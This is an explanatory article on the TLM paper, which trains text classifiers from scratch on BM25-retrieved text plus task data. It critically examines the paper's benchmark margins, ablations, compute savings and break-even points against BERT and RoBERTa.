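# "NLP From Scratch Without Large-Scale Pretraining": the TLM paper and Yang Zhilin's views on scaling

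## What the paper proposed and how the method works

Task-driven language modeling (TLM) is a method for training a neural network to sort texts into categories, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews. It needs labelled examples of one task and a large collection of general text. A search program selects the small part of the collection that most resembles the examples, and a network with random initial weights then trains on both that part and the examples. Yao, Zheng and colleagues introduced TLM in November 2021 in *NLP From Scratch Without Large-Scale Pretraining*. They reported that across eight classification tasks it scored about as well on average as RoBERTa-Large, a widely used language model, with roughly a hundredth of the training computation.

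Xingcheng Yao and Yanan Zheng share first authorship of the paper, and Xiaocong Yang is third author. The last and corresponding author is Zhilin Yang (Yang Zhilin in Chinese order), who founded Moonshot AI in 2023. All four listed Tsinghua University as an affiliation. They published the final version at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2022.

### The usual route in 2021

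Most research systems in natural language processing (NLP) since 2018 had learned in two steps, as *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) describes. In pretraining, a network learns from a huge general corpus without targeting a particular task. In fine-tuning, it trains a little further on labelled examples of one task.

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known version of this routine. Its pretraining relied mainly on masked language modeling. The program picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a passage and hides most of them, and the network predicts the originals from the words on both sides. This requires no labels, so any text will do. BERT used about 16 GB of text from books and English Wikipedia. To fine-tune BERT for classification, a researcher adds one small output layer and continues training all the weights on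 the labelled examples.

A year later, in *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) found that BERT's training had been stopped much too early. They kept its architecture and its word-prediction objective, dropped a side task of predicting whether two passages belong together, and trained for longer, in bigger batches, on 160 GB of text. The resulting model beat BERT on all nine tasks of GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests.

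Pretraining takes far more computation than fine-tuning. Anyone starting from the released BERT weights could reproduce each of Devlin and colleagues' fine-tuning results in an hour or less on a single Cloud TPU, one of Google's machine-learning processors. Liu and colleagues used 1,024 graphics processors (GPUs) for about a day for an early pretraining run, and their final model took a longer one. Nearly everyone therefore downloaded models that a few laboratories had pretrained.

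Yao and colleagues thought this division of labour was bad for the field. A fine-tuned model's performance depends largely on the pretrained model underneath, but a group that cannot afford pretraining can only experiment with fine-tuning, not with new architectures or pretraining objectives. Yao's team said it hoped TLM would help in "democratizing NLP" by letting most researchers experiment freely with architectures, loss functions and algorithms at a level close to the best existing systems.

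Izsak, Berchansky and Levy (2021) had made the same complaint in *How to Train BERT with an Academic Budget*, which described pretraining as a luxury for a few well-funded industry labs. By combining known software and training tricks, they pretrained a BERT-type model in 24 hours on one server with eight modest GPUs, for an estimated $50 to $100 a run. On the GLUE average, it came within 0.4 points of the smaller of the two BERT models. So when TLM appeared seven months later, a lab with one server could already pretrain a model similar to the small BERT and reuse it for any number of classification tasks.

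Training RoBERTa, however, remained out of reach for most academic researchers. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 of them and found that they typically had between one and eight GPUs for days at a time. Only 17% reported pretraining models of under a billion parameters. By the team's measurements, repeating RoBERTa's training would take about 50 days on eight A100 GPUs, which cost about $19,000 each.

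### Two premises

TLM is based on two ideas. The first is that most of a general corpus is redundant for any single task. Yao and colleagues compare the network to a student cramming for an exam, who reviews only a few chapters out of all the world's books. The second is that labelled examples teach a task far more efficiently than unlabelled text does, so training should include them from the start and not only at the end.

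The cramming comparison is a bit generous, because a student who opens a chemistry textbook the night before the exam can already read, while a network with random weights has to learn English from the same text that prepares it for the task. The redundancy premise is therefore stronger than it looks, since it requires the text that resembles the task to also teach the network as much of the language as the task requires. The paper presents this premise as a hypothesis and tests it with experiments.

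### The algorithm

The general corpus is denoted $\mathcal{D}$. The task data, $\mathcal{T}$, is a set of pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is a text and $y_i$ is its label. The goal is a model $f$ that estimates the probability of each label given a text.

Retrieval comes first. Each text $x_i$ becomes a query to a search engine, which ranks the documents in $\mathcal{D}$ by BM25, a formula that has been standard in search since the 1990s. In its common form, the score of a document $d$ is

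$$\text{score}(d, x) = \sum_{w \in x} \text{IDF}(w)\,\frac{n(w,d)\,(k_1+1)}{n(w,d) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,|d|/\ell\right)}$$

where $n(w,d)$ counts how often the word $w$ occurs in $d$, $|d|$ is the document's length, $\ell$ is the average length in the corpus, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants. The factor $\text{IDF}(w)$ is large for words that few documents contain and close to zero for words like "the". Repeating a word raises the score by less and less, and long documents get a discount because they contain more words of every kind. Word order makes no difference, and neither does meaning.

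The engine returns the $K$ best documents for each example. Merging these lists gives a pool $\mathcal{S}$, which the authors call external data; the task's own examples are the internal data. For tasks with very long texts, such as product reviews, they found it more efficient to search with extracted keywords alone. The search does not use the labels.

Training then starts from random weights. The network has the same architecture as BERT, with one output layer that predicts hidden words and another that predicts the label. In the first stage it minimises a joint loss:

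$$\rho_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mlm}}(\mathcal{S}) + \rho_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mlm}}(\mathcal{T}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\mathcal{T})$$

Each loss is an average over the texts in the set named in brackets. The masked language modeling loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mlm}}$, is high when the network gives the hidden words a low probability. The task loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$, is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The network is therefore trained to fill in hidden words in both the retrieved text and the task's own text, and to do the task itself. $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ set the weights of the two word-filling losses, relative to a weight of one for the task loss.

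The implementation treats $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ differently, although they look alike in the formula. $\rho_2$ is an ordinary multiplier. $\rho_1$ is a whole number, and instead of multiplying the external loss by it, the program runs $\rho_1$ batches of external data for every batch of internal data. If the network changes little during one such cycle, the updates add up to roughly what the weighted formula specifies. Running separate batches also helps in practice, because 99 different batches of text contain more information than one batch with its loss multiplied by 99.

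The second stage sets both weights to zero, leaving only $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ on the labelled examples. Yao and colleagues say this stage is the same as ordinary fine-tuning.

The settings depend heavily on how many labels a task has. In the smaller configurations, the authors set $K$ to 5,000 for tasks with fewer than 5,000 examples and to 50 for tasks with more than 100,000. They chose $\rho_1$ by trial from eight values between 1 and 1,999, and $\rho_2$ from 20, 100 and 1,000. Tasks with few labels generally got a large $\rho_1$, so their models trained mostly on retrieved text.

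### A worked example

ChemProt is a dataset drawn from biomedical abstracts. The task is to classify the relation between a chemical and a protein in a sentence. Gururangan and colleagues count 4,169 labelled training examples and 13 kinds of relation. In one sentence, for example, a substance abbreviated FCEO inhibits nitric oxide and prostaglandin E2 by suppressing the expression of two enzymes, inducible nitric oxide synthase (iNOS) and cyclooxygenase-2 (COX-2).

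BM25 scores documents against this sentence mostly by its enzyme names. "Significantly" and "by" are so common that they add almost nothing to a document's score, while "cyclooxygenase" is rare and adds a lot. Yao and colleagues print two of the retrieved passages. One is about compounds that reduce COX-2 and iNOS, which mediate inflammation, and is close to the query in meaning. The other is about immune factors in the testis and shares little with the query besides the name iNOS. Still, a network that has to fill in hidden words around "nitric oxide synthase" may well learn something useful from both.

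At the small scale, which uses the least compute of the paper's three configurations, $K$ was 5,000 for this task, so retrieval for the 4,169 examples could return up to 20.8 million documents. The merged pool was only 0.7 GB, from a corpus built to match BERT's 16 GB. If all 20.8 million documents had been different, they would have averaged about 34 characters each, so the lists must overlap heavily, with the same biomedical documents appearing for many sentences.

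The first stage ran for 150,000 steps, each on a batch of 256 sequences of 128 tokens. With $\rho_1$ at 999, one batch in a thousand was internal, so the stage had 150 batches of ChemProt sentences, enough for about nine passes over the labelled examples, and 149,850 batches of masked language modeling on retrieved text. Even in the internal batches, masked language modeling had twenty times the weight of classification, because $\rho_2$ was 20. The network got very little practice at classification before the second stage, which is probably why its ChemProt score fell so far without that stage.

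### Why a word-matching search

BM25 was an old-fashioned choice for 2021. Neural retrievers, which compare texts by meaning, were already doing better on many searches. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, where the passage with the answer uses the word "villain". A term-matching system has trouble connecting the two. The paper's retriever turns questions and passages into vectors and finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. On a set of real Google queries, its top 20 results contained the answer 78.4% of the time, against 59.1% for BM25. It did better than BM25 on four of the five question sets tested. It did worse on the fifth, where the people writing the questions had the passage in front of them and so tended to reuse its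 words.

Yao and colleagues concede that a neural retriever might find better text. They did not use one because they wanted to keep the method simple and fast and, more fundamentally, because such retrievers depend on pretraining. The one that Karpukhin and colleagues built consists of two BERT networks. If TLM had used it, Yao and colleagues could not have claimed that their method works without a pretrained model. They also say in their conference slides that neural retrievers might need pretrained encoders.

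They also suggest that matching words may be an advantage in technical fields, where much of the content is in proper nouns, and the ChemProt passages support this fairly well. Matching words is less reliable for everyday language. One product review in their data complains of poor quality because a phone case broke when it fell on a tile floor. For that review, BM25 returned two irrelevant passages, one on recommendation algorithms and one on books that sell badly, both containing the words "poor" and "quality".

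### How TLM differs from adapting a pretrained model

Earlier researchers had also chosen extra text to suit a task. Gururangan and colleagues took RoBERTa, which was already pretrained, and continued its masked language modeling on text from the task's field, for instance 47 GB of biomedical papers, before fine-tuning it. They also tried retrieval on ChemProt. They used a lightweight model to find the nearest matches to each ChemProt sentence among a million sentences from biomedical papers, then trained RoBERTa further on those matches. With 50 matches per sentence, RoBERTa's score rose from 81.9 to 83.3, compared with 84.2 when it trained on the full biomedical collection.

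TLM changes two things in that procedure. It starts from random weights instead of RoBERTa, which Gururangan and colleagues used, and it searches a general corpus instead of a specialised one. Using a general corpus helps because a specialised corpus in the right field may not exist or may not be open to outsiders. Starting from random weights is the bolder change, since the retrieved text in the earlier work only had to refine a model that could already process English well. Training from scratch on selected text had a partial precedent, which Gururangan and colleagues cite. In 2019, Xiang Dai and others looked for the best corpus on which to pretrain a model from scratch for a single task, recognising names in text.

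### What "pretraining" means in the title

Whether TLM avoids pretraining depends on how pretraining is defined. Yao and colleagues write in a footnote on the first page that pretraining, in the broadest sense, is any training on other objectives before the target task. But they use the word only for training a language model on a large general corpus without a particular task in mind, as with BERT.

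By the broad definition of pretraining, TLM does pretrain, at least on small tasks. In the first stage of the ChemProt run, 999 of every 1,000 batches were masked language modeling on general text, with BERT's architecture and essentially BERT's objective. Ordinary fine-tuning followed. TLM differed from BERT in that it used the task data to select the text and trained on much less of it. "Without Large-Scale Pretraining" is a fair title if the emphasis is on "large-scale".

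The description fits better when a task has many labeled examples. AG News, which involves sorting news articles by topic, has 115,000 training examples. For this task, the authors set $\rho_1$ to 1 at the small scale, so half of all batches in the first stage came from the task. Even so, they set $\rho_2$ to 100, which gave predicting hidden words 100 times the weight of predicting the topic.

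## The case that one task needs little text

Yao and colleagues tested TLM on eight classification tasks that Gururangan and colleagues had assembled, two from each of four fields. The biomedical tasks are ChemProt and RCT, which involves labelling each sentence of a medical abstract by its role, such as method or result. The computer science tasks are ACL-ARC, where the network classifies why one paper cites another, and SciERC, where it classifies how two technical terms relate. The news tasks are AG News and HyperPartisan, a small set of articles, some of them extremely one-sided. The review tasks are IMDB, which involves sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and Helpfulness, which involves predicting whether an Amazon review is helpful.

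All scores are F1 scores out of 100, which fall when a model wrongly puts texts in a category or misses texts that belong there. For six tasks, the TLM paper averages the scores over categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. For ChemProt and RCT, it pools all the examples. Each score is the mean of three runs with different random seeds, which control the chance elements of training.

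TLM came in three scales, and the authors compared each with a pretrained model that they had fine-tuned themselves.

| TLM scale | TLM parameters | Training text (average) | TLM score | Pretrained model | Its parameters and text | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 109 million | 0.91 GB | 83.78 | BERT-Large | 355 million, 16 GB | 83.82 |
| Medium | 109 million | 1.21 GB | 84.71 | RoBERTa-Base | 125 million, 160 GB | 84.12 |
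| Large | 355 million | 3.64 GB | 85.74 | RoBERTa-Large | 355 million, 160 GB | 85.50 |

Equal scores support the premise that most of a general corpus is redundant nearly as well as higher scores would. The large TLM models scored about the same as RoBERTa-Large with the same number of parameters and about 2% as much training text. The small ones matched BERT-Large with less than a third of its parameters. TLM matched its baselines at all three scales, so the result was probably not a fluke of one configuration.

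### How thin the margins are

In a caption on the paper's first page, Yao and colleagues write that TLM "slightly outperforms RoBERTa-Large". The average scores support this claim more than the scores for individual tasks do.

| Task | Training examples | Test examples | RoBERTa-Base | TLM medium | RoBERTa-Large | TLM large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperPartisan | 515 | 65 | 93.53 | 94.05 | 95.16 | 95.16 |
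| ACL-ARC | 1,688 | 139 | 68.34 | 72.37 | 72.80 | 72.19 |
| SciERC | 3,219 | 974 | 81.35 | 81.88 | 82.62 | 83.29 |
| ChemProt | 4,169 | 3,469 | 82.60 | 83.24 | 84.62 | 85.12 |
| RCT | 18,040 | 30,135 | 87.23 | 87.28 | 87.53 | 87.50 |
| IMDB | 20,000 | 25,000 | 95.43 | 93.97 | 96.20 | 95.77 |
| AG News | 115,000 | 7,600 | 94.02 | 93.96 | 94.30 | 94.34 |
| Helpfulness | 115,251 | 25,000 | 70.45 | 70.90 | 70.73 | 72.49 |

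At the large scale, TLM leads by 1.76 points on Helpfulness, which accounts for 0.22 of its 0.24-point average lead across the eight tasks. On the other seven tasks, TLM leads by an average of 0.02 points. The Helpfulness gain looks real, since the test set has 25,000 reviews and the standard deviations across seeds are only 0.33 and 0.62.

The medium-scale lead of 0.59 points is bigger but less trustworthy. About 0.50 points of it come from ACL-ARC, where RoBERTa-Base's three runs had a standard deviation of 7.27 points, so its mean has a standard error of about 4.2 points. That is as large as the 4.03-point gap on that task.

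Averaging over seeds also doesn't remove the luck in which 139 examples are in the test set. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated how far one model must beat another for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a test set of 147 examples and a baseline that is right 94.5% of the time, they estimated about 5.3 points of accuracy. The threshold for ACL-ARC is probably higher, because weaker models tend to disagree on more examples. The problem is worse for HyperPartisan, where a single article changes accuracy by 1.5 points.

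The tasks with large test sets give more reliable numbers, but two of them, RCT and AG News, barely distinguish good models from weaker ones. Large TLM is within 0.04 points of RoBERTa-Large on both, but BERT-Base, the smaller BERT model, is also close, at 87.00 and 93.50. If ten times more text and a network three times the size improve a score by less than a point, a tie on that task is weak evidence that TLM can replace them.

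IMDB is a harder test of the claim. It has 25,000 test reviews, and the pretrained models range from 93.77 for BERT-Base to 96.20 for RoBERTa-Large. TLM trails its counterpart at every scale, by 1.68, 1.46 and, for the large model, 0.43 points. Each gap is larger than the standard deviations across seeds. Across all eight tasks, it is fair to say that TLM performs about as well as the pretrained models, but not better.

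### How much the choice of text matters

To find out what makes TLM work, Yao and colleagues removed or changed one part at a time. They scored these runs on development sets, which are labelled examples set aside for tuning, so the scores are not comparable with the test scores above. For example, small TLM scores 86.07 on SciERC's development set and 80.51 on its test set.

The runs are comparable with each other, though. The same SciERC result, 86.07 with a standard deviation of 0.48, appears in four of the paper's ablation tables, so the experiments evidently share a reference run. That run used 5,000 retrieved documents per example and roughly a thousand batches of retrieved text for every batch of task data. The paper does not report how much text the authors used when they chose it at random.

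| Training text | SciERC | ChemProt |
|---|---|---|
| Task examples only | 51.23 | 55.05 |
| With randomly chosen general text | 83.80 | 80.65 |
| With the 50 best BM25 matches per example | 77.61 | 77.21 |
| With the 500 best matches | 82.39 | 81.44 |
| With the 5,000 best matches | 86.07 | 83.64 |
| With BM25 matches from a corpus ten times larger | 87.41 | 84.99 |

Most of the improvement comes from having general text at all, evidently because the few thousand sentences of task data are too few to learn English from. On SciERC, random text adds 32.6 points to the score from task data alone, and choosing the text with BM25 adds another 2.3. On ChemProt, the two steps add 25.6 and 3.0 points.

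Two or three points still matter here, because BERT-Base and RoBERTa-Large differ by only 2.04 points on the eight-task average. If TLM had used random text, it would probably have finished below all the pretrained models on tasks like these, so the paper's central result depends on retrieval.

Quantity matters as well as relevance. Going from 500 to 5,000 documents per example adds only weaker matches, yet it raises the SciERC score by 3.7 points. Random text even beats the 500 best matches on SciERC, although not on ChemProt. SciERC needed 1.6 GB of text, or roughly a quarter of a billion words, which is a tenth the size of BERT's corpus.

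The larger corpus also helped only when BM25 selected the text. With random selection, the SciERC score went from 83.80 to 83.10 and the ChemProt score from 80.65 to 80.73, changes well within the variation between seeds. This makes sense because a larger corpus contains better matches for a search engine to find, while a random sample from it is much like one from a smaller corpus. TLM therefore benefits from having a lot of text to search, even though it trains on little.

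Relevance had a similar effect in Gururangan and colleagues' retrieval experiment, which used an already pretrained RoBERTa. Further training on the nearest biomedical sentences raised its ChemProt score by 1.4 points, while the same number of random ones left it unchanged. Further training on Amazon reviews, which come from an unrelated field, lowered the score by 2.5 points.

Large tasks need much less outside text. On AG News, TLM scored 93.41 with none and 94.51 with 50 documents per example, and retrieving more did not raise the score.

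### How much early labels matter

The evidence is weaker for TLM's other premise, that labelled examples should be part of training from the start. One set of runs used only retrieved text in the first stage and kept the labels for fine-tuning. ChemProt fell from 83.64 to 82.50. SciERC fell from 86.07 to 85.66, which is less than the 1.58-point standard deviation of its runs without task data. The paper calls the task data indispensable, but Yao and colleagues' conference slides call training on external data alone "suboptimal", which is about right. On these small tasks, ordinary masked language modeling on well-chosen text, followed by fine-tuning, gets within about a point of the full method.

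Some of the benefit of early task data comes from its text rather than its labels. $\rho_2$ is the weight on predicting hidden words in the task's examples, and when it was set to zero, the first stage used those examples only for classification. The score on RCT fell from 88.08 to 85.75 and on SciERC from 86.07 to 83.31, while the score on ChemProt hardly changed. SciERC's score was also lower than when the first stage had no task data, so early training on classification may even have hurt it. The exact weight seems unimportant once it is above zero, since values of 20, 100 and 1,000 gave similar results.

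The best mix of retrieved text and task data depends on how many labelled examples the task has. Helpfulness scored highest, at 71.02, with equal numbers of batches ($\rho_1 = 1$), and fell to 69.35 when $\rho_1$ was 999. ChemProt rose from 73.27 to 83.64 with the same change. A likely reason is that the network could memorise ChemProt's 4,169 sentences, since an equal mix would repeat them about 4,600 times over the usual 150,000 steps.

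Leaving out the second stage lowered scores most on small tasks, whose first stage includes little classification training. ChemProt fell from 83.64 to 69.30 and ACL-ARC from 76.37 to 57.00, while IMDB fell by 2.2 points and AG News by 0.5.

### Whether the pretrained models got a fair chance

To their credit, Yao and colleagues tuned RoBERTa-Base themselves instead of copying its scores from an older paper, which could have made TLM look better than it is. The scores Gururangan and colleagues published for RoBERTa-Base average 81.25 on the eight tasks. Yao's team got 82.24 with the published settings and 84.12 with its own. Medium TLM beat that last score by 0.59 points, whereas its lead over the published scores would have been 3.46.

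The main change was longer fine-tuning. The earlier recipe used 3 or 10 passes over the labelled examples, in batches of 16. The new one used 30,000 steps with batches of 32, or more than 1,800 passes over HyperPartisan's 515 training articles. RoBERTa-Base's score on that task rose from 88.50 to 93.53.

TLM was still tuned more than RoBERTa. Its two loss weights were tuned for each task and scale, and the number of steps, batch size and sequence length were also adjusted. For RoBERTa, the paper lists one fine-tuning setting for all tasks. Better settings had already raised RoBERTa-Base's average by 1.9 points, about three times medium TLM's lead, so tuning RoBERTa separately for each task might have closed the gap.

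Yao and colleagues also checked whether TLM's advantage came from masked language modeling on the task's own text, which the standard baselines lacked. Adding that loss to RoBERTa-Base raised its average to 84.43, leaving medium TLM 0.28 points ahead. They call the gain marginal and say it doesn't affect their main conclusion, which is reasonable if the conclusion is that the models are about equal. On Helpfulness, however, the added loss raised RoBERTa-Base to 71.12, slightly above medium TLM's 70.90. They report no run with the added loss for RoBERTa-Large, and Helpfulness accounts for nearly all of large TLM's lead over that model.

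The strongest competitor in the TLM paper is a RoBERTa-Base trained further on text from the task's field and then on the task's own text, following Gururangan and colleagues. Fine-tuned with the TLM paper's improved settings, it averaged 85.57, against 85.74 for large TLM. The adapted model has 125 million parameters and large TLM has 355 million. Medium TLM, which is closer in size to the adapted model, scored 84.71. *Farewell to Aimless Large-scale Pretraining* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) later reported 85.31 for a 109-million-parameter network trained on the large-scale TLM data. At a similar size, adapted RoBERTa is a little more accurate, but it also needs between 11 and 48 GB of text from the right field.

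The paper does not report training RoBERTa further on the text that TLM retrieves. This comparison would show whether starting from random weights lowers accuracy, which matters to anyone who can download RoBERTa.

### Beyond the eight tasks

Yao and colleagues also tested the small-scale TLM on eight tasks from GLUE, which include judging whether two questions mean the same thing and whether one sentence follows from another. TLM averaged 82.60 and BERT-Base 82.97. The scores are comparable, as Yao and colleagues say, but TLM was 0.37 points behind BERT-Base here, whereas it was 0.32 points ahead on the original eight tasks.

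TLM did slightly better than BERT-Base at judging whether sentences are grammatical, and the two tied at spotting duplicate questions. TLM did worse on all three tasks that involve inference between texts. On the largest of these, MNLI, it scored 83.3 and 83.9 on the two halves of the evaluation data, while BERT-Base scored 84.5 on both. The paper doesn't report how much GLUE scores varied between seeds, so some of these gaps may be noise.

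Some evidence suggests that inference needs more general text than sorting by topic does. In *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022) pretrained small networks only on a task's own text. These networks beat an off-the-shelf pretrained network on AG News, a topic-sorting task, by 94.34 to 93.72, but lost to it on MNLI, an inference task, by 78.39 to 82.29.

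The GLUE experiment tested TLM only at its small scale, against BERT-Base. All of the paper's evidence that TLM can match RoBERTa-Large therefore comes from the original eight tasks.

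## What the compute saving covers and what it leaves out

TLM's main appeal was its low compute use, which the paper measures per task. A lab that has trained TLM on film reviews and now wants to classify chemistry sentences must retrieve new text and train a new network from random weights, whereas it could fine-tune the same pretrained RoBERTa model for both tasks. How much compute TLM saves therefore depends on how many tasks a lab has and which computation is counted.

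### How the paper counts compute

Yao and colleagues measure compute in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations in training, with a standard estimate:

$$\text{FLOPs} = 6 \times \text{training tokens} \times \text{parameters}$$

Running one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to change the weights takes about four more per parameter. The number of training tokens is the number of steps times the batch size times the sequence length, so text used twice counts twice.

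For AG News, the large TLM model trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences, each 128 tokens long. That is 16.4 billion tokens, which for a model with 355 million parameters takes about $3.5 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs. RoBERTa-Large took $4.36 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs.

| Tasks (large scale) | Training tokens | FLOPs per task | Saving against RoBERTa-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, ChemProt, RCT | 16.4 billion | $3.5 \times 10^{19}$ | 125-fold |
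| HyperPartisan, SciERC | 19.7 billion | $4.2 \times 10^{19}$ | 104-fold |
| ACL-ARC, Helpfulness | 32.8 billion | $7.0 \times 10^{19}$ | 62-fold |
| IMDB | 131 billion | $2.8 \times 10^{20}$ | 16-fold |

The average over the eight tasks is $7.59 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, a 57-fold saving. IMDB accounts for nearly half of the total because its long reviews needed sequences of 512 tokens. Without IMDB, the saving would be 93-fold. The paper's phrase "two orders of magnitude" overstates the average saving but is about right for most of the tasks.

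These first-stage figures alone reproduce the paper's reported average, so its total leaves out the final fine-tuning and the BM25 search. Leaving out fine-tuning hardly changes the total, because fine-tuning a model of this size with the paper's recipe for RoBERTa would add at most about $10^{18}$ FLOPs, even if every text filled 512 tokens. The paper doesn't report how much compute the search takes.

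### RoBERTa as the yardstick

Large TLM and RoBERTa-Large have the same number of parameters, so the whole saving comes from training on fewer tokens. The formula gives about 2 trillion tokens for RoBERTa-Large and an average of 36 billion for large TLM. Both models made dozens of passes over their training text.

Training RoBERTa-Base took 55 times as much compute as training BERT-Base, but it scored only 0.66 points higher on average across these eight tasks. This makes it easy to show a large compute saving against RoBERTa. Medium TLM used 186 times less compute than RoBERTa-Base, but only 3.4 times less than BERT-Base, which it beat by 1.25 points.

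Yao and colleagues point out that TLM's advantage is bigger at the larger scales, and suggest that larger pretrained models store more general knowledge that a given task doesn't need. That may be true, but much of the increase probably comes from the change of baseline, since TLM was compared with BERT at the small scale and with RoBERTa at the other two.

### How many tasks it takes to break even

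Dividing the compute used to pretrain a model by the compute TLM uses per task gives the number of tasks at which the two approaches use the same total compute. The paper doesn't do this calculation, but it reports the totals needed for it. The calculation can leave out fine-tuning because both approaches end with it.

| TLM scale | FLOPs per task | Pretrained model | Its FLOPs | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
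| Small | $2.74 \times 10^{18}$ | BERT-Base | $2.79 \times 10^{19}$ | 10 tasks |
| Small | $2.74 \times 10^{18}$ | BERT-Large | $9.07 \times 10^{19}$ | 33 tasks |
| Medium | $8.30 \times 10^{18}$ | RoBERTa-Base | $1.54 \times 10^{21}$ | 186 tasks |
| Large | $7.59 \times 10^{19}$ | RoBERTa-Large | $4.36 \times 10^{21}$ | 57 tasks |

Training large TLM for all eight of the paper's main tasks took about 14% of RoBERTa-Large's compute. The saving was smaller on GLUE, where training small TLM for all eight tasks took roughly four-fifths as much compute as pretraining BERT-Base. This produced eight single-task models with a slightly lower average score than BERT-Base.

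Yao and colleagues recommend TLM for a researcher with four datasets or a company improving one recommender system, but say pretrained models might still be preferable for someone with 1,000 tasks. By their own figures, the switch to pretrained models should come well before 1,000 tasks.

The calculation also assumes that RoBERTa still has to be pretrained. The pretrained model is free to download, and fine-tuning it takes at most about $10^{18}$ FLOPs per task. Large TLM therefore uses 1/57 of the compute needed to pretrain RoBERTa-Large, but at least 70 times as much as fine-tuning the downloaded model. In an appendix, the paper describes the compute of large TLM as comparable to that of a RoBERTa-Base adapted to the task's field. This can only be right if the comparison leaves out RoBERTa-Base's original pretraining, which alone took 20 times as much compute as large TLM.

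TLM makes the most sense when there is no suitable pretrained model to download. Someone testing a new architecture or training objective can't reuse RoBERTa's weights and has to pretrain again for every variant. With TLM, they could try ten variants of a large model on one average task using 17% of the compute needed to pretrain RoBERTa-Large once. Testing each variant on all eight tasks would still take only a seventh of the compute needed to pretrain each one. Yao's team had this use in mind when it wrote about democratizing the field, and the reuse objection is much weaker here. A researcher would still have to show that what works on one task also works in general pretraining.

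### The cost of tuning

The total also leaves out the compute used to search for good settings. Yao and colleagues report running a grid search over the two loss weights for every task at every scale, and a full grid is 24 runs. At the large scale, 24 runs of average length would use about 42% of RoBERTa-Large's compute for one task, which would shrink the 57-fold saving to 2.4-fold. The grid would use one and a half times RoBERTa-Large's compute for IMDB, and more than three times for all eight tasks. Yao and colleagues don't say whether every run went to full length, so these are upper estimates for the grid itself.

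If TLM's development compute is counted, RoBERTa's should be too. Liu and colleagues also trained many trial models before their final one, and the figure of $4.36 \times 10^{21}$ doesn't include them. But RoBERTa was developed once, whereas TLM may need tuning again for each new task. Trying 24 settings for fine-tuning RoBERTa-Large would use about a third as much compute as a single average run of large TLM.

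A new user probably wouldn't need the full grid, because the paper's ablations suggest a good mix for a given number of labels. Two or three trial runs might be enough, which would keep most of the saving for a single task.

### What TLM gives up

A network trained with TLM classifies text into one set of labels. Large pretrained language models such as GPT-3 can attempt a new task without further training, from a few examples in the prompt (few-shot use) or from instructions alone (zero-shot use). Yao and colleagues accept that TLM "trades generality for efficiency" and call few-shot and zero-shot learning a crucial problem for future work. They also say extending TLM to text generation would be straightforward, but they test only classification.

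A general model's ability to work without labeled task data matters more than the break-even point. People can try out a task before collecting any labels, and many of the things they now do with language models were never defined as tasks with training sets. A collection of separate TLM classifiers, however large, can't provide this ability.

Yao and colleagues suggest in their conference slides that multi-task learning, which trains one network on many tasks together, could solve the problem. The paper also raises the possibility of combining TLM with a small pretrained model, but it tests neither idea. It also doesn't report what happens when a TLM model built for one task is fine-tuned on another, which would have been an easy way to find out how narrow these models are.

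### Later evidence on task text

Later researchers cited the TLM paper, and *Farewell to Aimless Large-scale Pretraining* reused its retrieved data, but nobody seems to have published a rebuttal or an independent replication of the whole method. The evidence below is relevant to the same question, but it does not come from tests of TLM.

Krishna and colleagues pretrained only on each task's own text, using ten classification datasets of between 27 MB and 1.4 GB. On seven of them, their 14-million-parameter network beat the same architecture pretrained on books and Wikipedia, but always by less than a point.

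The relevance of the text explains only part of this. As a control, they pretrained on random Wikipedia text of the same size as each dataset. The dataset's own text did better on eight of the ten, but again usually by less than a point. Apparently, pretraining on a few tens of megabytes of almost any English with a good training objective is enough to do fairly well on simple classification. This probably doesn't hold for much smaller datasets such as ChemProt and SciERC, where TLM did badly without outside text.

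Some of these models also did well on tasks other than the one whose text they were pretrained on. The one pretrained on Yahoo questions and answers scored 79.53 on GLUE after fine-tuning, against 79.43 for the off-the-shelf model and 53.20 for a network with random weights. The one pretrained on Amazon reviews, the largest dataset, scored only 66.14. A TLM network might therefore be a reasonable starting point for other classification tasks, depending on the text it learned from. On SQuAD, a question-answering task where the model has to find the answer in a passage, a model pretrained on the task's own text scored 63.0, well below the off-the-shelf model's 76.0.

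### Matching text to tasks at larger scales

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study of general language models done largely at Apple, provides the best measurement of how much relevant text helps. The researchers represented 10 million web documents and training examples from ten standard benchmarks as vectors, then ranked the documents by their similarity to each example. Each document's score was its best rank across all the examples. They then trained a fast classifier to predict these scores, applied it to two web corpora of 24 trillion and 6.3 trillion tokens, and kept the top tenth.

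They trained more than 500 models, with budgets from about $10^{19}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOPs, and fitted scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with compute. From these they calculated a compute multiplier, which is how many times as much compute a baseline would need to reach the same score. Matched text had a multiplier of 4.7 over unfiltered text and 2.1 over DCLM-Baseline, a strong existing filter. The multiplier over DCLM-Baseline was 1.8 on one corpus and 2.5 on the other.

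These multipliers are far below TLM's 57, but they measure something different. The study compared models at the best balance of size and training length for each budget, so the result couldn't be inflated by a baseline like RoBERTa, which was trained for very long with little benefit on the tasks in question. It also targeted ten benchmarks together. The multiplier over unfiltered text ranged from 1.8 on WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun refers to, to 10.4 on the easy science questions of ARC-Easy. Selecting relevant text helps most when the useful knowledge is concentrated in particular documents.

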